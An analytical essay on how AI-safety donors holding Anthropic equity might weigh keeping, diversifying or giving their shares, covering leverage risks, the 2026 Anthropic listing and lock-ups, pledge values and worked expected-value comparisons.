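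The donation adviser whose estimates appeared in the last section guessed that Anthropic would grow from just under 0.3% of the world's wealth to 13% by the time superintelligence arrives, while new share issues would halve existing owners' stakes. An existing share would then grow about 22-fold relative to the world's wealth, which the adviser rounded to 25-fold. The adviser guessed that AI companies as a whole would grow from 4% of the world's wealth to 60%, or 15-fold. On these guesses, an ordinary basket of AI shares would do worse than Anthropic, so the case for switching depends on leverage or on picking better shares.

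Matching Anthropic's 25-fold growth with the AI basket would not take much leverage. Suppose the growth takes six years, borrowing costs 4% a year and the basket has 25% volatility. An investor who borrows about 25 cents for each dollar of their own, and keeps that ratio steady, would match the growth with a volatility of about 31%.

Anthropic's own volatility is probably much higher. One reader guessed that it was twice as risky as an ordinary company worth $100 billion, which is about twice as risky as the whole market. Allowing for uncertainty, the reader put Anthropic at three to five times the risk of a broad index fund and two to three times the risk of an unleveraged AI or semiconductor fund. If the American market's volatility is 16%, Anthropic's would be roughly 50% to 80%.

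The reader then compared investments at equal risk. Someone willing to accept the volatility of Anthropic shares could instead hold an index fund with three to five times leverage. The shares are the better choice only if their expected return exceeds the cost of borrowing by three to five times as much as the index's does. If the index is expected to return five percentage points a year more than the cost of borrowing, the shares have to be expected to return 15 to 25 points more.

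A donor who thinks the market prices Anthropic about right has no reason to expect that much, and should prefer the index fund even without leverage. But the spring estimate of safety money described earlier came with a forecast that Anthropic would grow about 80% a year, and a donor who believes that forecast will not prefer an index fund. To compete, other AI shares would have to beat the cost of borrowing by about 25 to 38 percentage points a year. Only someone who thinks investors badly underestimate AI would find that believable.

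Comparing investments at equal risk also assumes leverage that no sensible foundation would use. With five times leverage, a 20% fall in the index wipes out the fund unless it sells as prices fall, and American shares fell by more than that in 2008, 2020 and 2022. A donor who moves from Anthropic shares to an AI fund can take much less risk, or can give up that safety by borrowing until the risk is as high as before, in the hope of a higher return.

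The adviser went further, estimating that a very aggressive and skilful investor who paid no tax could grow their share of the world's wealth 400-fold. Readers objected that strategies that work for a small fund cannot absorb hundreds of billions of dollars, and that some of AI's gains will go to private companies whose shares outsiders cannot buy early. They also warned that a heavily leveraged investor could lose everything if events differed only slightly from what they expected. The adviser agreed that the figure was unstable and that the post had not justified it.

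Other readers worried about speeding up AI. One thought that buying shares in large listed companies made little difference, but that a fund such as Situational Awareness probably helped chip companies innovate, and so would be worse for the world than keeping Anthropic stock. Leverage doubles or triples the effect of a purchase, and the donor still has the same incentive to play down the risks of AI.

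### The Nvidia comparison

In the autumn of 2025, a commenter on LessWrong claimed that leveraged public AI shares were not obviously worse than lab equity. Nvidia shares bought half with money borrowed at 5.5% interest had returned about 120% a year since January 2021, or roughly 40-fold in total. The commenter had the impression that people with lab equity had not done much better.

The commenter admitted to some cherry-picking and offered a fairer example, an equally leveraged mix of Google, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. It had returned about 64% a year, or roughly tenfold over the same period. That is a quarter of the gain in the first example, which required guessing the single best company. The mix was still chosen with hindsight, but so was Anthropic, since many AI start-ups founded around 2021 are now worth little or nothing.

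A return of 120% a year can also conceal large losses along the way. An investor who began 2022 with $1 million and borrowed another $1 million to buy Nvidia would have held $800,000 of shares after that year's 60% fall, and owed at least $1 million. An investor who sold shares as the price fell, to keep the loan equal to their own remaining money, would have kept at most 16 cents of each dollar they started with (0.4 squared), and would have needed to multiply that more than sixfold to recover.

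The comparison is also out of date. Anthropic's valuation more than tripled between Kaufman's post and the following summer. Some of that increase came from issuing new shares, but few leveraged portfolios can have kept up.

### What a fall did to a leveraged AI fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started the fund Situational Awareness in early 2025 with less than $1 billion. Reports of its peak size range from over $20 billion to about $45 billion. According to Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’*, he had borrowed heavily to bet on companies such as the memory-chip maker SK Hynix and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. When AI shares fell in July 2026, several of the fund's main holdings lost half their value or more. Its lenders made margin calls, demanding more money to back their loans, and the fund had to sell into a falling market.

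Aschenbrenner's fund lost 67% in the month. Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, bought most of the fund's listed shares at a 10% discount. In a letter that Sen and Saini reported for Reuters, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had come "closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us". He compared the episode to a bank run, because other investors sold the shares they knew the fund owned, which lowered prices and weakened the fund further.

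Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Take Big Hit in July After Bruising AI Selloff* reports other funds' results for the same month. The yearly figure for Situational Awareness comes from Zhang's (2026) Chinese-language article, *Wall Street's "AI Stock God" Lost 67% in July*.

| Fund | July 2026 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | −67% | about +80% |
| Whale Rock (technology) | −21.7% | +35.1% |
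| Altimeter (AI) | −11% | +34% |
| Tiger Global (technology) | −4.8% | +9.4% |
| Viking (little AI) | −0.2% | +2.5% |

The leveraged fund still had the best return for the year. But it had been up about 270% at the end of May, and anyone who joined at that point lost half their money in two months. A safety donor who sold Anthropic shares that spring to buy into the fund would have been much worse off than one who did nothing.

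The fund's unlisted Anthropic shares helped it to survive. A forum reader calculated that the fund would show an 80% gain if it had put a quarter of its money in Anthropic, that quarter had risen 620%, and everything else had gone to zero. The rest did not all go to zero, because the fund kept some listed shares that it had fully paid for, but Anthropic probably provided much of the gain. Zhang reports that the fund agreed one night to sell its Anthropic shares for $3.5 billion and withdrew the next morning. *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) describes the price that bidders were offered, but despite its title, Aschenbrenner's letter confirms that the fund kept its stake. If the $3.5 billion included the discount, the fund would have given up nearly $900 million by selling.

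None of this rules out light borrowing. A donor who borrows 25 cents for each dollar of their own loses about 63% if AI shares halve, and is wiped out only if they fall by 80%. The combined size of donors' investments is a harder problem. With 25% leverage, the $68 billion of Anthropic equity that the adviser thought might go to AI safety would buy $85 billion of AI shares, about five times the portfolio that Citadel took over. Nvidia and Google are big enough to absorb that, but the smaller companies that made Situational Awareness rich are not. If many safety donors owned those smaller companies with borrowed money, they could all have to sell in the same week.

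### What Anthropic's staff did

According to onvista's *Anthropic beendet Verkaufsrunde* (2026), a German report that cites Bloomberg, Anthropic staff sold fewer shares in the spring 2026 tender offer than buyers wanted, at the price set in the February funding round. Staff apparently held back because they expected a listing within the year and rapid growth in sales. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $19 billion in March to more than $30 billion shortly afterwards. Transformer likewise found that many employees who expect very powerful AI soon thought the company was worth more than its valuation.

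Staff who kept their shares were right that the price would rise, and by the summer the shares were worth up to two and a half times as much. That does not settle whether a donor should have kept them, because a bad bet can still win. Staff who only expected AI to do well could have sold their Anthropic shares and bought shares in other AI companies. A better reason to keep Anthropic in particular was that staff could see how fast its products were improving and selling.

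The result also depended on when a donor wanted to spend. A donor planning large grants in 2028 could wait for the listing, but one who had promised to pay a new organisation's salaries for two years put those jobs at risk by waiting.

### Less risk in the wealth, more in the grants

In *Most donors get risk wrong* (August 2026), Lewars made a different case for selling. He argued that donors keep the money they plan to give in a single volatile company, then give it only to charities with the strongest evidence. He advised them to take less risk with the wealth and more with the grants. He accepted that a donor who diversifies may give less in total if the shares keep rising.

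He thought one reason for the mismatch was that a failed grant hurts more than a failed investment. A donor can blame the market for a fall in shares, but has to explain a bad grant to a spouse, a co-founder or the friend who recommended it. Investors can also use prices to decide when to sell. Charities have no such prices, so donors keep funding projects that don't work to avoid admitting a mistake.

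There is a better reason than the one Lewars gives for treating risk in grants differently from risk in wealth. If 100 donors each back an independent project with a 4% chance of great success, four projects will succeed on average, and usually between two and six, so the total is fairly predictable. If the same donors all own Anthropic shares, their wealth rises and falls together. A cause can therefore take much more risk in its grants than in its wealth, as long as the projects do not all depend on the same idea.

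Few donors make enough grants to benefit. Lewars took the 4% from venture capital, where about that share of investments returns more than ten times the money. A donor who makes five such grants has an 82% chance of no great success. It takes 17 grants for an even chance of at least one, and 57 for a 90% chance. Lewars therefore suggested that donors join others in a fund that makes dozens of grants a year. He disclosed that he runs a fund of this kind in global health.

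Lewars proposed, as a starting point, putting 70% of giving into charities backed by good evidence, 20% to 30% into funds that accept risk, and up to 10% into direct bets on unproven projects. A reader asked why a donor should have a safe core instead of giving everything to the few projects with the highest expected value. Lewars replied that he had not wanted to recommend something so extreme without knowing the donor, and that he would still spread the bets.

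The proportions fit global health better than AI safety. Global health has charities supported by randomised trials, and money is reaching them quickly. GiveWell has lowered its standard from eight times its benchmark to six, which it thinks could direct another $90 million to grants it would otherwise have turned down. AI safety has no charities with that kind of evidence, since nobody can run a trial on preventing an AI takeover. A safety donor who follows Lewars would take most of the risk in choosing people and projects, and keep at least the next two years' promised grants in assets that do not fall with AI shares.

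The LessWrong writer would keep the investment risk and change only its source. That could suit money a donor does not expect to spend for many years, if AI shares are cheap. Lewars's advice is safer for money already promised to grantees, because a margin call can come when payroll is due.

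## November 2026: the Anthropic listing and the fall in its shares

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Investors had bought the shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic first proposed. The offering closed the next day. It raised $93.5 billion from 1.127 billion shares, the largest on record (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Nearly all of this money went to Anthropic. Existing holders received about $2 billion, so the listing gave donors little to spend at first, but it gave them a public price and a timetable for selling.

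### From $83 to $126

The shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at just over $97. American share indexes hit seven-month lows the same day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The stock fell below the offer price on 24 November (The Straits Times, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*) and kept falling the next day, then recovered quickly. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives the low point, and the German article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) gives the closing prices from 27 November onwards.

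| Date | Price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | about $97 | +17% |
| 24 November, early trading | $82.78 | −0.3% |
| 25 November, lowest point | $73.85 | −11% |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | +11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 4 December, close | $126.00 | +52% |

The fall in Anthropic's shares was part of a wider market decline. The S&P 500 and the Dow had both dropped at least 10% from their recent peaks, and investors worried about rising interest rates and the cost of data centres. Many large listings also lose their early gains. In 2012, for example, Facebook's shares fell below their offer price on the second day of trading.

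### Two ways to value the company

By 3 December, Anthropic's share price had risen by almost half from the offer price. The valuations in news reports rose by only 9%, from $1.5 trillion at the offer price to $1.63 trillion, because they counted different sets of shares. The first figure is a *fully diluted* valuation, which includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as stock awards to staff. The second is the ordinary market value, which counts only existing shares.

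On the first day, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed an ordinary market value of $1.27 trillion at $96 a share, which implies about 13 billion shares. The fully diluted count is about 18 billion. At $126 a share, Anthropic's ordinary market value is about $1.66 trillion and its fully diluted value is about $2.3 trillion.

Private funding rounds normally use the fully diluted share count, so $1.5 trillion is the figure to compare with May's $965 billion valuation. About $120 billion of the difference is cash from the new investors. Allowing for that cash, a share held since May was worth roughly 40% more at the offer price, and by 4 December it was worth more than twice its May value.

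### When holders can sell

Most holders could not take that profit. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the prospectus timetable, under which the lock-up ends in stages. Current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell some shares on the first day. Staff could sell up to 10% of their holding then, and can sell another 35% after Anthropic's first results as a listed company, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. A market strategist quoted by Financial Express expects those results in January.

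| Date | Main release | Most shares that can come free |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | First 10% for staff | 316 million |
| 15 December 2026 | Investors with less than 0.5% of the company | 303 million |
| 5 January to 2 February 2027 | Three further releases | 1.0 billion |
| After the 2026 annual results | Another 35% for staff, then five smaller releases over ten weeks | 4.1 billion |
| After the first-quarter results, or 17 May 2027 if earlier | Much of what staff still hold, and up to 29% of the founders' shares | 3.0 billion |
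| June to autumn 2027 | Releases after the first- and second-quarter results | 4.9 billion |
| After the third-quarter results, or 18 November 2027 if earlier | The rest of the founders' shares | 1.9 billion |

These are upper limits, and holders may sell far fewer. The 15 December figure comes from Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, and the others come from the prospectus as it stood before Anthropic set the final price.

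The rules for early investors depend on the size of their stake. Those with more than 0.5% of the fully diluted company, worth about $7.5 billion at the offer price, can face restrictions for up to a year, with some earlier releases. Jaan Tallinn's holding is not public, and neither is that of the unnamed nonprofit that now holds Moskovitz and Tuna's stake, so either could be above or below the threshold.

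After the first two chances to sell, staff must use a *10b5-1 plan*, named after an American rule against insider trading. The seller fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in writing. The legal minimum wait before the first sale is 30 days, but Anthropic is making many employees wait 60. An employee with a 60-day wait who wants cash for grants on 17 May would have to sign the plan by 18 March. This weakens the earlier argument that staff should keep their shares because they can see how well the products are selling, since they can no longer act quickly on what they see. Donors who had already decided to sell gradually lose very little, and the plan helps them stick to that decision.

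Today's price may also be a poor guide to what holders will get in the spring. Only about 6% of the company's shares trade freely, so modest buying or selling moves the price a lot. Index funds have to buy the stock as it joins the indexes they follow. JPMorgan estimates they would need to buy $12.7 billion of it if Anthropic enters the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December, which Nasdaq has not confirmed. The shares that can first be sold on 15 December are worth about $38 billion at $126 each.

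### What the promises consist of

Anthropic's founders, staff and board have made four large promises to charity, all in shares. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays figures from the news site TechCrunch, gives the sizes of the last three. The table converts each promise into a number of shares and values it at three prices.

| Promise | Shares | At $73.85 (25 November) | At $83 (offer) | At $126 (4 December) |
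|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledges | 1.35 billion | $100 billion | $112 billion | $170 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | $63 billion | $71 billion | $107 billion |
| Company match of staff gifts | 0.55 billion | $41 billion | $46 billion | $69 billion |
| Staff's own pledged gifts | 0.24 billion | $18 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |

The total rose by about $150 billion between 25 November and 4 December. That increase is nearly a hundred times what the donation adviser quoted earlier expected philanthropists to give to AI safety in 2026. Much of the money will go to other causes, but any budget a charity based on these promises in November was out of date within days.

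The founders' pledges are the largest and the least certain. They are "voluntary, revocable", according to the headline of Canelakes (2026). The founders may also have a reason to move slowly. The Russian site Astera, in *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, reports that after the listing the seven founders would own about 22% of the main class of shares but have 51.1% of the votes. In many companies, a share loses its extra votes when a founder sells it or gives it away. If that is true at Anthropic, the founders would lose their voting majority by keeping their pledges.

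Staff gifts are more certain once the shares are in a charitable account, but in March the donation adviser guessed that staff had promised and not yet transferred about 99% of the equity meant for these accounts. About half of employees take part in the matching scheme, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September.

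The match comes in Class N stock, the kind that Google and Nvidia bought. They received restricted shares, which they can resell only under certain conditions. If the matched shares carry the same restrictions, a charitable account could have to keep its Anthropic stock for some time after its donor wanted to switch to something safer.

Gifts from staff also raise a problem for the groups that check Anthropic's work. The company's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, as Transformer reported in March. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of the policy, has acknowledged that staff could be a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might review the company. If the account sells the shares first and gives the group cash, the group has no direct stake in Anthropic, but its next grant still depends on Anthropic's share price.

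The Public Benefit Fund is a different kind of promise, because Anthropic keeps control of the money. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund may support nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, but it may not fund lobbying or political campaigns. Its first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Safety groups that criticise Anthropic probably cannot rely on it for funding.

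A higher share price makes the fund's shares worth more and can also bring it more shares. The fund starts with 5% of the company's shares, and the board can choose to add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50%. According to UA.News, the first threshold is about $124.50 a share, and the stock closed above that on 4 December. If a single close is enough, the board could already add about 340 million shares, worth $43 billion. Together with the 50% rise in price, that would more than double the fund's value. Although Anthropic chooses the fund's mission, the arrangement works like mission hedging with leverage.

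### What funders and charities did

Coefficient Giving began to respond months before the listing. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expected much more money to go to global health in the future, KSL reported. Berger said that month that Coefficient might grow a lot, partly because "we want to spend faster in response to these trends". This is Kaufman's argument for giving before the new donors arrive, applied on a much larger scale. It partly supports the reader who told Kaufman that big funders would already have moved their grants forward, although the largest increase so far was in global health, where money is easy to spend.

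The founders each sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering, which would have brought in 52% more on 4 December. If they apply the 80% pledge to these sales, about $1.6 billion will go to charity. That week, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to the Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children that is unrelated to AI safety.

Krishna Rao, the finance chief, sold 830,000 shares on 27 November at an average of $90.60, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Reaches New 1-Year High*. The same shares would have sold for $29 million more a week later. The analysts MarketBeat lists have price targets ranging from $90 to $300.

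Charities are preparing without counting on the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months looking for obstacles to growing quickly. One was that recipients need a phone, which costs about $15, so it raised investment for a larger supply. The phones will be useful even if the Anthropic money is late. A safety group can prepare less in this way, because it mainly lacks experienced people and would have to pay them while it waited.

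Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has talked to a couple of Anthropic employees but puts more effort into the advisers who will guide them. Its director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to depend on one funder. The collapse of FTX taught them that. Anthropic money is safer than FTX money in one respect. Kaufman told Transformer that charities had to worry about returning FTX grants, but nobody could reclaim gifts that Anthropic staff had already made from honestly earned shares, even if the whole industry crashed.

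People who study or work in philanthropy disagree about how quickly AI staff will give. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, expects young AI staff to give sooner than earlier generations of rich donors did, which would benefit his company. The historian Benjamin Soskis also expects more urgency, but he notes that few technology executives have "managed to empty the safe".

In March the donation adviser made a more specific forecast, that large giving to longtermist causes, on Coefficient's scale or above, would probably start three to nine months after a listing. That means between 19 February and 19 August 2027, so nobody can check it yet. The adviser also expected staff to be able to sell only a tiny amount in the first six months, but they could sell 10% at once and can probably sell up to 45% by early 2027. The offer price valued Anthropic at two-thirds more than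 the adviser's guess of about $900 billion for a listing at the end of the year.

These differences make an early start more likely. If staff and the other insiders had sold all 316 million shares at the first day's close and given safety work the 14% that the adviser expects from staff overall, safety groups would have received about $4.3 billion, more than twice their estimated income for 2026. Staff probably sold much less, because many held back when they had the chance to sell in the spring.

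The founders could also give as much as forecast from May, when they can sell 29% of their shares, worth about $62 billion at $126 a share. Whether they do depends on how many good grants their advisers can find by then and how they feel about selling so soon.

### What the first weeks of trading can show

The shares lost a third of their value over five days of trading, between the opening on 19 November and the low on 25 November. This was a poor start for a mission hedge, because the donors' money shrank while the need for it stayed about the same. Investors were partly worried about data centres, and a slower build-out would slow AI. But no sensible forecaster would have cut their estimate of the pace of AI by a third in a week, so most of the fall must have come from something else.

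The recovery gave mixed evidence on whether Anthropic shares hedge against AI danger. On 30 November the stock rose 16%. That day Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its next large model by six weeks for safety reasons, and he proposed more government oversight. If investors were rewarding caution, the shares rose on news that made AI slightly safer, whereas a hedge should rise when AI becomes more dangerous. On 3 December they rose another 8%, after Anthropic's research on breaking the mathematics behind modern encryption had led the National Security Agency to call for faster upgrades. In this case the shares rose with the danger, as a hedge should. Other news may have contributed to these rises, since MSCI was adding the stock to its world indexes on 30 November and an analyst had forecast strong growth.

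More data will not soon show how well the hedge works. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.3 from zero at the usual 5% significance level takes about 43 independent observations. With one good measurement of AI progress each quarter, that would take almost 11 years, and the Metaculus forecast puts AGI about six years away. Donors will have to judge the hedge mainly by argument.

Volatility is also hard to estimate from so few days. The five daily returns from 30 November to 4 December have a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points, or about 92% a year, which is above the 50% to 80% that the reader in the last section estimated. But even if returns follow a bell curve, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 260%, and the first weeks after a listing are usually more volatile than later ones.

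These events also give mixed support to the case for moving into other AI shares. In early trading on 20 November Nvidia, AMD and CoreWeave all fell with Anthropic, so a donor who had switched to them would still have lost money. On 23 November most AI shares jumped after Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive, but Anthropic missed the rally. On 4 December Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft fell after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets, while Anthropic gained 4%, apparently because investors thought it would take OpenAI's customers. On those two days a donor who held only Anthropic was betting on how one company would do against its competitors, which is the risk that diversifying is meant to remove.

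Even a few days of price changes matter when a donor has already promised money. Suppose an employee told a charity on the first morning that it could expect $1 million, and set aside 8,969 shares at $111.50 to pay for it. Those shares would have raised about $662,000 at the low on 25 November and $1.13 million on 4 December. Selling them on the first morning, within the 10% limit, would have raised the full amount before tax, and the employee could have kept all their other shares.

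## December 2026: the three strategies compared in a worked example

An Anthropic employee with shares to sell in December 2026 can keep them, sell them and buy something less risky, or sell them and give the money away. The example below scores these choices for a donor who has lab shares worth 1 today. With the first two choices, the donor gives away whatever is left after two years. All the numbers are invented, so the scores matter less than how easily they change when the numbers do.

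| | Boom | Disappointment | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | AI advances fast and AI shares rise | AI disappoints and its shares fall | AI advances fast but its shares fall |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Lab shares after two years | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Index fund after two years | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Good done per dollar | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

A dollar given today does 1 unit of good. In the slump it does 2, because the danger is growing while most other safety donors have lost money. After a disappointment there is less urgency, so it does 0.5. The 1.5 in the boom is what a mission hedger might assume. To score a strategy, multiply the probability, the money and the good per dollar in each case, then add the results:

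holding = 0.40 × 3 × 1.5 + 0.35 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 × 2 = 1.80 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 2.05

diversifying = 0.40 × 1.3 × 1.5 + 0.35 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.78 + 0.16 + 0.40 = 1.34

giving now = 1

Holding does twice as much good as giving now, and nearly nine-tenths of its score comes from the boom. But the boom might also make many other donors rich, so that a dollar then does only 0.4 units of good. In that case, the boom adds 0.48 to holding's score instead of 1.80, and 0.21 to diversifying's instead of 0.78. Giving now then scores highest at 1, followed by diversifying at 0.77 and holding at 0.73.

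If v is the good that a dollar does in the boom, holding scores 1.2v + 0.25 and diversifying scores 0.52v + 0.56. Holding is better than giving now when v is above about 0.62. Diversifying is never the best choice with these numbers, because it beats holding only when v is below about 0.45, and giving now beats both in that range.

### When lab shares earn no more than the index

Holding also has a higher average return than diversifying in this example, which has little to do with hedging. Lab shares are worth 1.405 on average after two years, and the index fund is worth 1.035. By the covariance identity, when v is 1.5, about two-thirds of holding's lead over diversifying comes from the higher average return and one-third from having the money when it does more good.

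A donor who has no reason to think that investors undervalue the labs should remove the first part. Lowering the lab shares' value in the boom from 3 to 2.075 does this by making their expected value the same as the index's: 0.40 × 2.075 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.035. Holding then scores 0.83v + 0.25.

| Good per dollar in the boom (v) | Give now | Diversify | Hold, lab shares triple in the boom | Hold, same average return as the index |
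|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 0.62 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.34 | 2.05 | 1.50 |

If average returns are equal, giving now is best when v is below about 0.85, diversifying is best between 0.85 and 0.98, and holding is best above that. The range for diversifying is narrow because it is best only where it is better than both giving now and holding. If a donor cannot give the money yet, perhaps because they have not found the right grant, diversifying is better than holding whenever v is below 0.98.

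The hedge alone still has some value. When v is 1.5, holding does as well as diversifying if lab shares reach about 1.8 in the boom. At that figure, the shares lose about 7% on average while the index gains 3.5%, so the donor could give up roughly ten percentage points of expected wealth for the hedge.

The index fund's return of under 2% a year is low, though. Michael Dickens assumed 7% a year for American shares in *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*. Raising the index's results in all three cases by the same proportion, so that it earns 7% a year, lifts diversifying to 1.48 when v is 1.5, almost level with holding.

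### A donor who supplies much of the money

These sums assume that every dollar in a given case does the same good. That suits a small donor. For a large one, suppose instead that the good done grows with the square root of the sum, so that four times as much money does twice as much good. With v at 1.5 and equal average returns:

holding = 0.40 × 1.5 × √2.075 + 0.35 × 0.5 × √0.3 + 0.25 × 2 × √0.4 = 0.86 + 0.10 + 0.32 = 1.28

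diversifying = 0.40 × 1.5 × √1.3 + 0.35 × 0.5 × √0.9 + 0.25 × 2 × √0.8 = 0.68 + 0.17 + 0.45 = 1.30

The small donor should hold, by 1.50 to 1.34, while diversifying is narrowly better for the large donor. If lab shares triple in the boom, the large donor should also hold, by 1.45 to 1.30.

The square root is a fairly mild form of diminishing returns, equivalent to a risk aversion of 0.5, compared with 1 for a logarithm and the 2 that Dickens used. With a logarithm, diversifying beats holding even if lab shares triple. The index fund then does as much good as a guaranteed 1.02, and the lab shares as much as a guaranteed 0.99. Dickens also pointed out that a logarithm cannot be right for very large sums, because it has no upper limit but a donor cannot raise the chance of a good AI outcome above 100%. The same is true of the square root. For a donor with billions, then, the case for keeping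 everything in lab shares depends on expecting a very high return.

### Which numbers each side would change

Most of the argument is about v. One way to break v down is to treat the 1.5 as the need for safety money in the boom and divide it by the growth in other people's giving, as the logarithmic rule implies. Giving now then beats holding if other people's giving grows more than about 2.4-fold in two years. Kaufman's example in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* has it growing tenfold in one year. The donation adviser's estimate of 1.6-fold a year compounds to 2.56-fold over two years, which makes v 0.59 and the value of holding 0.96, slightly less than giving now. Giving would probably grow faster than that in a boom, because the donors own AI shares.

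MacAskill and Davidson would change the lab shares' gain, since they expect returns of 10 to 100 times. If lab shares rise tenfold in the boom and v stays at 1.5, holding scores 6.25, far more than the other two strategies. v could stay high because, as they said on the Forethought podcast, they expect a period when prices change so quickly that donors who adapt faster than large institutions can find extraordinary bargains.

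If everyone else's giving also rises tenfold, as Carol N's reply for Manifund implies, v falls to 0.15 and holding scores 0.85, less than giving now. A hundredfold rise also gives 0.85, because the larger fortune and the lower value per dollar cancel out. For holding to beat giving now, AI workers that donors can hire would have to raise the need figure from 1.5 to about 1.9. MacAskill and Davidson may well be right about an increase that large, but the size of the gain in the shares is not evidence for it.

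In *Most donors get risk wrong*, Lewars focuses mainly on the slump, when he expects a dollar to be worth most. The example already doubles a dollar's value then. If v is 1.5, a dollar in the slump would have to do 3.6 units of good before diversifying beat holding at equal average returns, and more than 9 if lab shares triple in the boom. His argument is much stronger if v is lower. At 0.98, the doubling is already enough for diversifying to beat holding.

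The comparison also depends on how likely the slump is. The forum question from April 2026 about the movement's funding in effect amounts to assuming a more likely slump and a less likely boom. If the disappointment keeps its 35% probability, diversifying beats holding in the original example only when the slump is more than twice as likely as the boom (about 46% to 19%).

Lewars also gives a reason to doubt that lab shares will triple. He cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 American shares since 1926, in which most returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills and 4% of companies produced the entire net gain. The comparison is too pessimistic for Anthropic, which has already survived the stage at which most of those companies failed. Still, an employee who assumes a threefold gain should be able to explain why buyers at today's price have missed it.

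Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a newsletter version of the research note described earlier, adds that a longer wait, as in the disappointment, lets donors back politicians who start in junior offices. If funders can do more by the mid-2030s, a dollar saved until then may be worth far more than 0.5. Suppose it does 1.5 units of good after a disappointment and 1 in the boom. At equal average returns, diversifying then scores 1.39, holding 1.19 and giving now 1. Forethought also expects a slower path to make a crash in lab valuations more likely, which fits the low value of lab shares after a disappointment.

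The critic who expected disaster within months of a boom would set v near zero. With that value, holding scores 0.25 and diversifying scores 0.56. A donor who shares this view should give now, unless a dollar does at least 1.9 units of good after a disappointment, which could be true if slower AI offers the only real chance of success.

Two further disputes affect everything a donor spends later. One is whether the donor will still want to give the money away, and will give it well. A one-in-five chance that they will not raises the point at which holding overtakes giving now from 0.62 to 0.83. MacAskill and Davidson discussed reducing this risk by irrevocably handing control to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. The other dispute is how much the donor will learn by waiting. The LessWrong commenter's invented numbers made later money 21% more useful, which alone lowers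 that point from 0.62 to 0.48. Together, the two adjustments nearly cancel and put it at 0.65.

### Other AI shares

Comparing only one lab with an index fund omits the option that the LessWrong writer preferred in 2026, switching to other AI investments. To include it, this example splits the boom into two equally likely versions. In the first, Anthropic leads and its shares rise fivefold, but a dollar does only 1 unit of good because so many safety donors own those shares. In the second, a different lab leads, Anthropic shares end where they started, and a dollar does 2 units of good. A basket of AI shares triples in both versions.

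In the boom, Anthropic shares are still worth 3 on average, and a dollar still does 1.5 units of good on average. But the shares now score 0.20 × 5 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 × 2 = 1.40, while the basket scores 0.20 × 3 × 1 + 0.20 × 3 × 2 = 1.80. If the other two cases are unchanged, the totals are 1.65 for the shares and 2.05 for the basket. The donor gains by switching to the basket, without giving up expected return or any of the hedge against fast AI. This result depends on the basket doing as well as Anthropic on average.

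### Selling part, giving part and keeping part

For a small donor, a mixed plan always scores the weighted average of its parts, so it cannot beat the best single strategy. This is true even if the donor is unsure about v. A donor who thinks v is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.4 should use the average, 0.95. If lab shares triple in the boom, holding scores 1.39 and is clearly best. At equal average returns, diversifying scores 1.05, holding 1.04 and giving now 1.00. These scores are so close that other considerations can decide the choice, such as promises to grantees or the wish to judge the labs without a stake in them.

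A large donor gains a great deal from mixing, because the first grants in each period do the most good. Let F be the score from investing everything for two years. If the donor gives a share g now and invests the rest, the total is

√g + F × √(1 − g)

which is highest when g = 1 / (1 + F²). At equal average returns and with v at 1.5, the best split is 37% given now, 41% in the index fund and 22% in lab shares.

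| Large donor's plan | v = 1.5 | v = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Give everything now | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diversify everything | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| Hold everything | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| A third in each | 1.64 | 1.17 |
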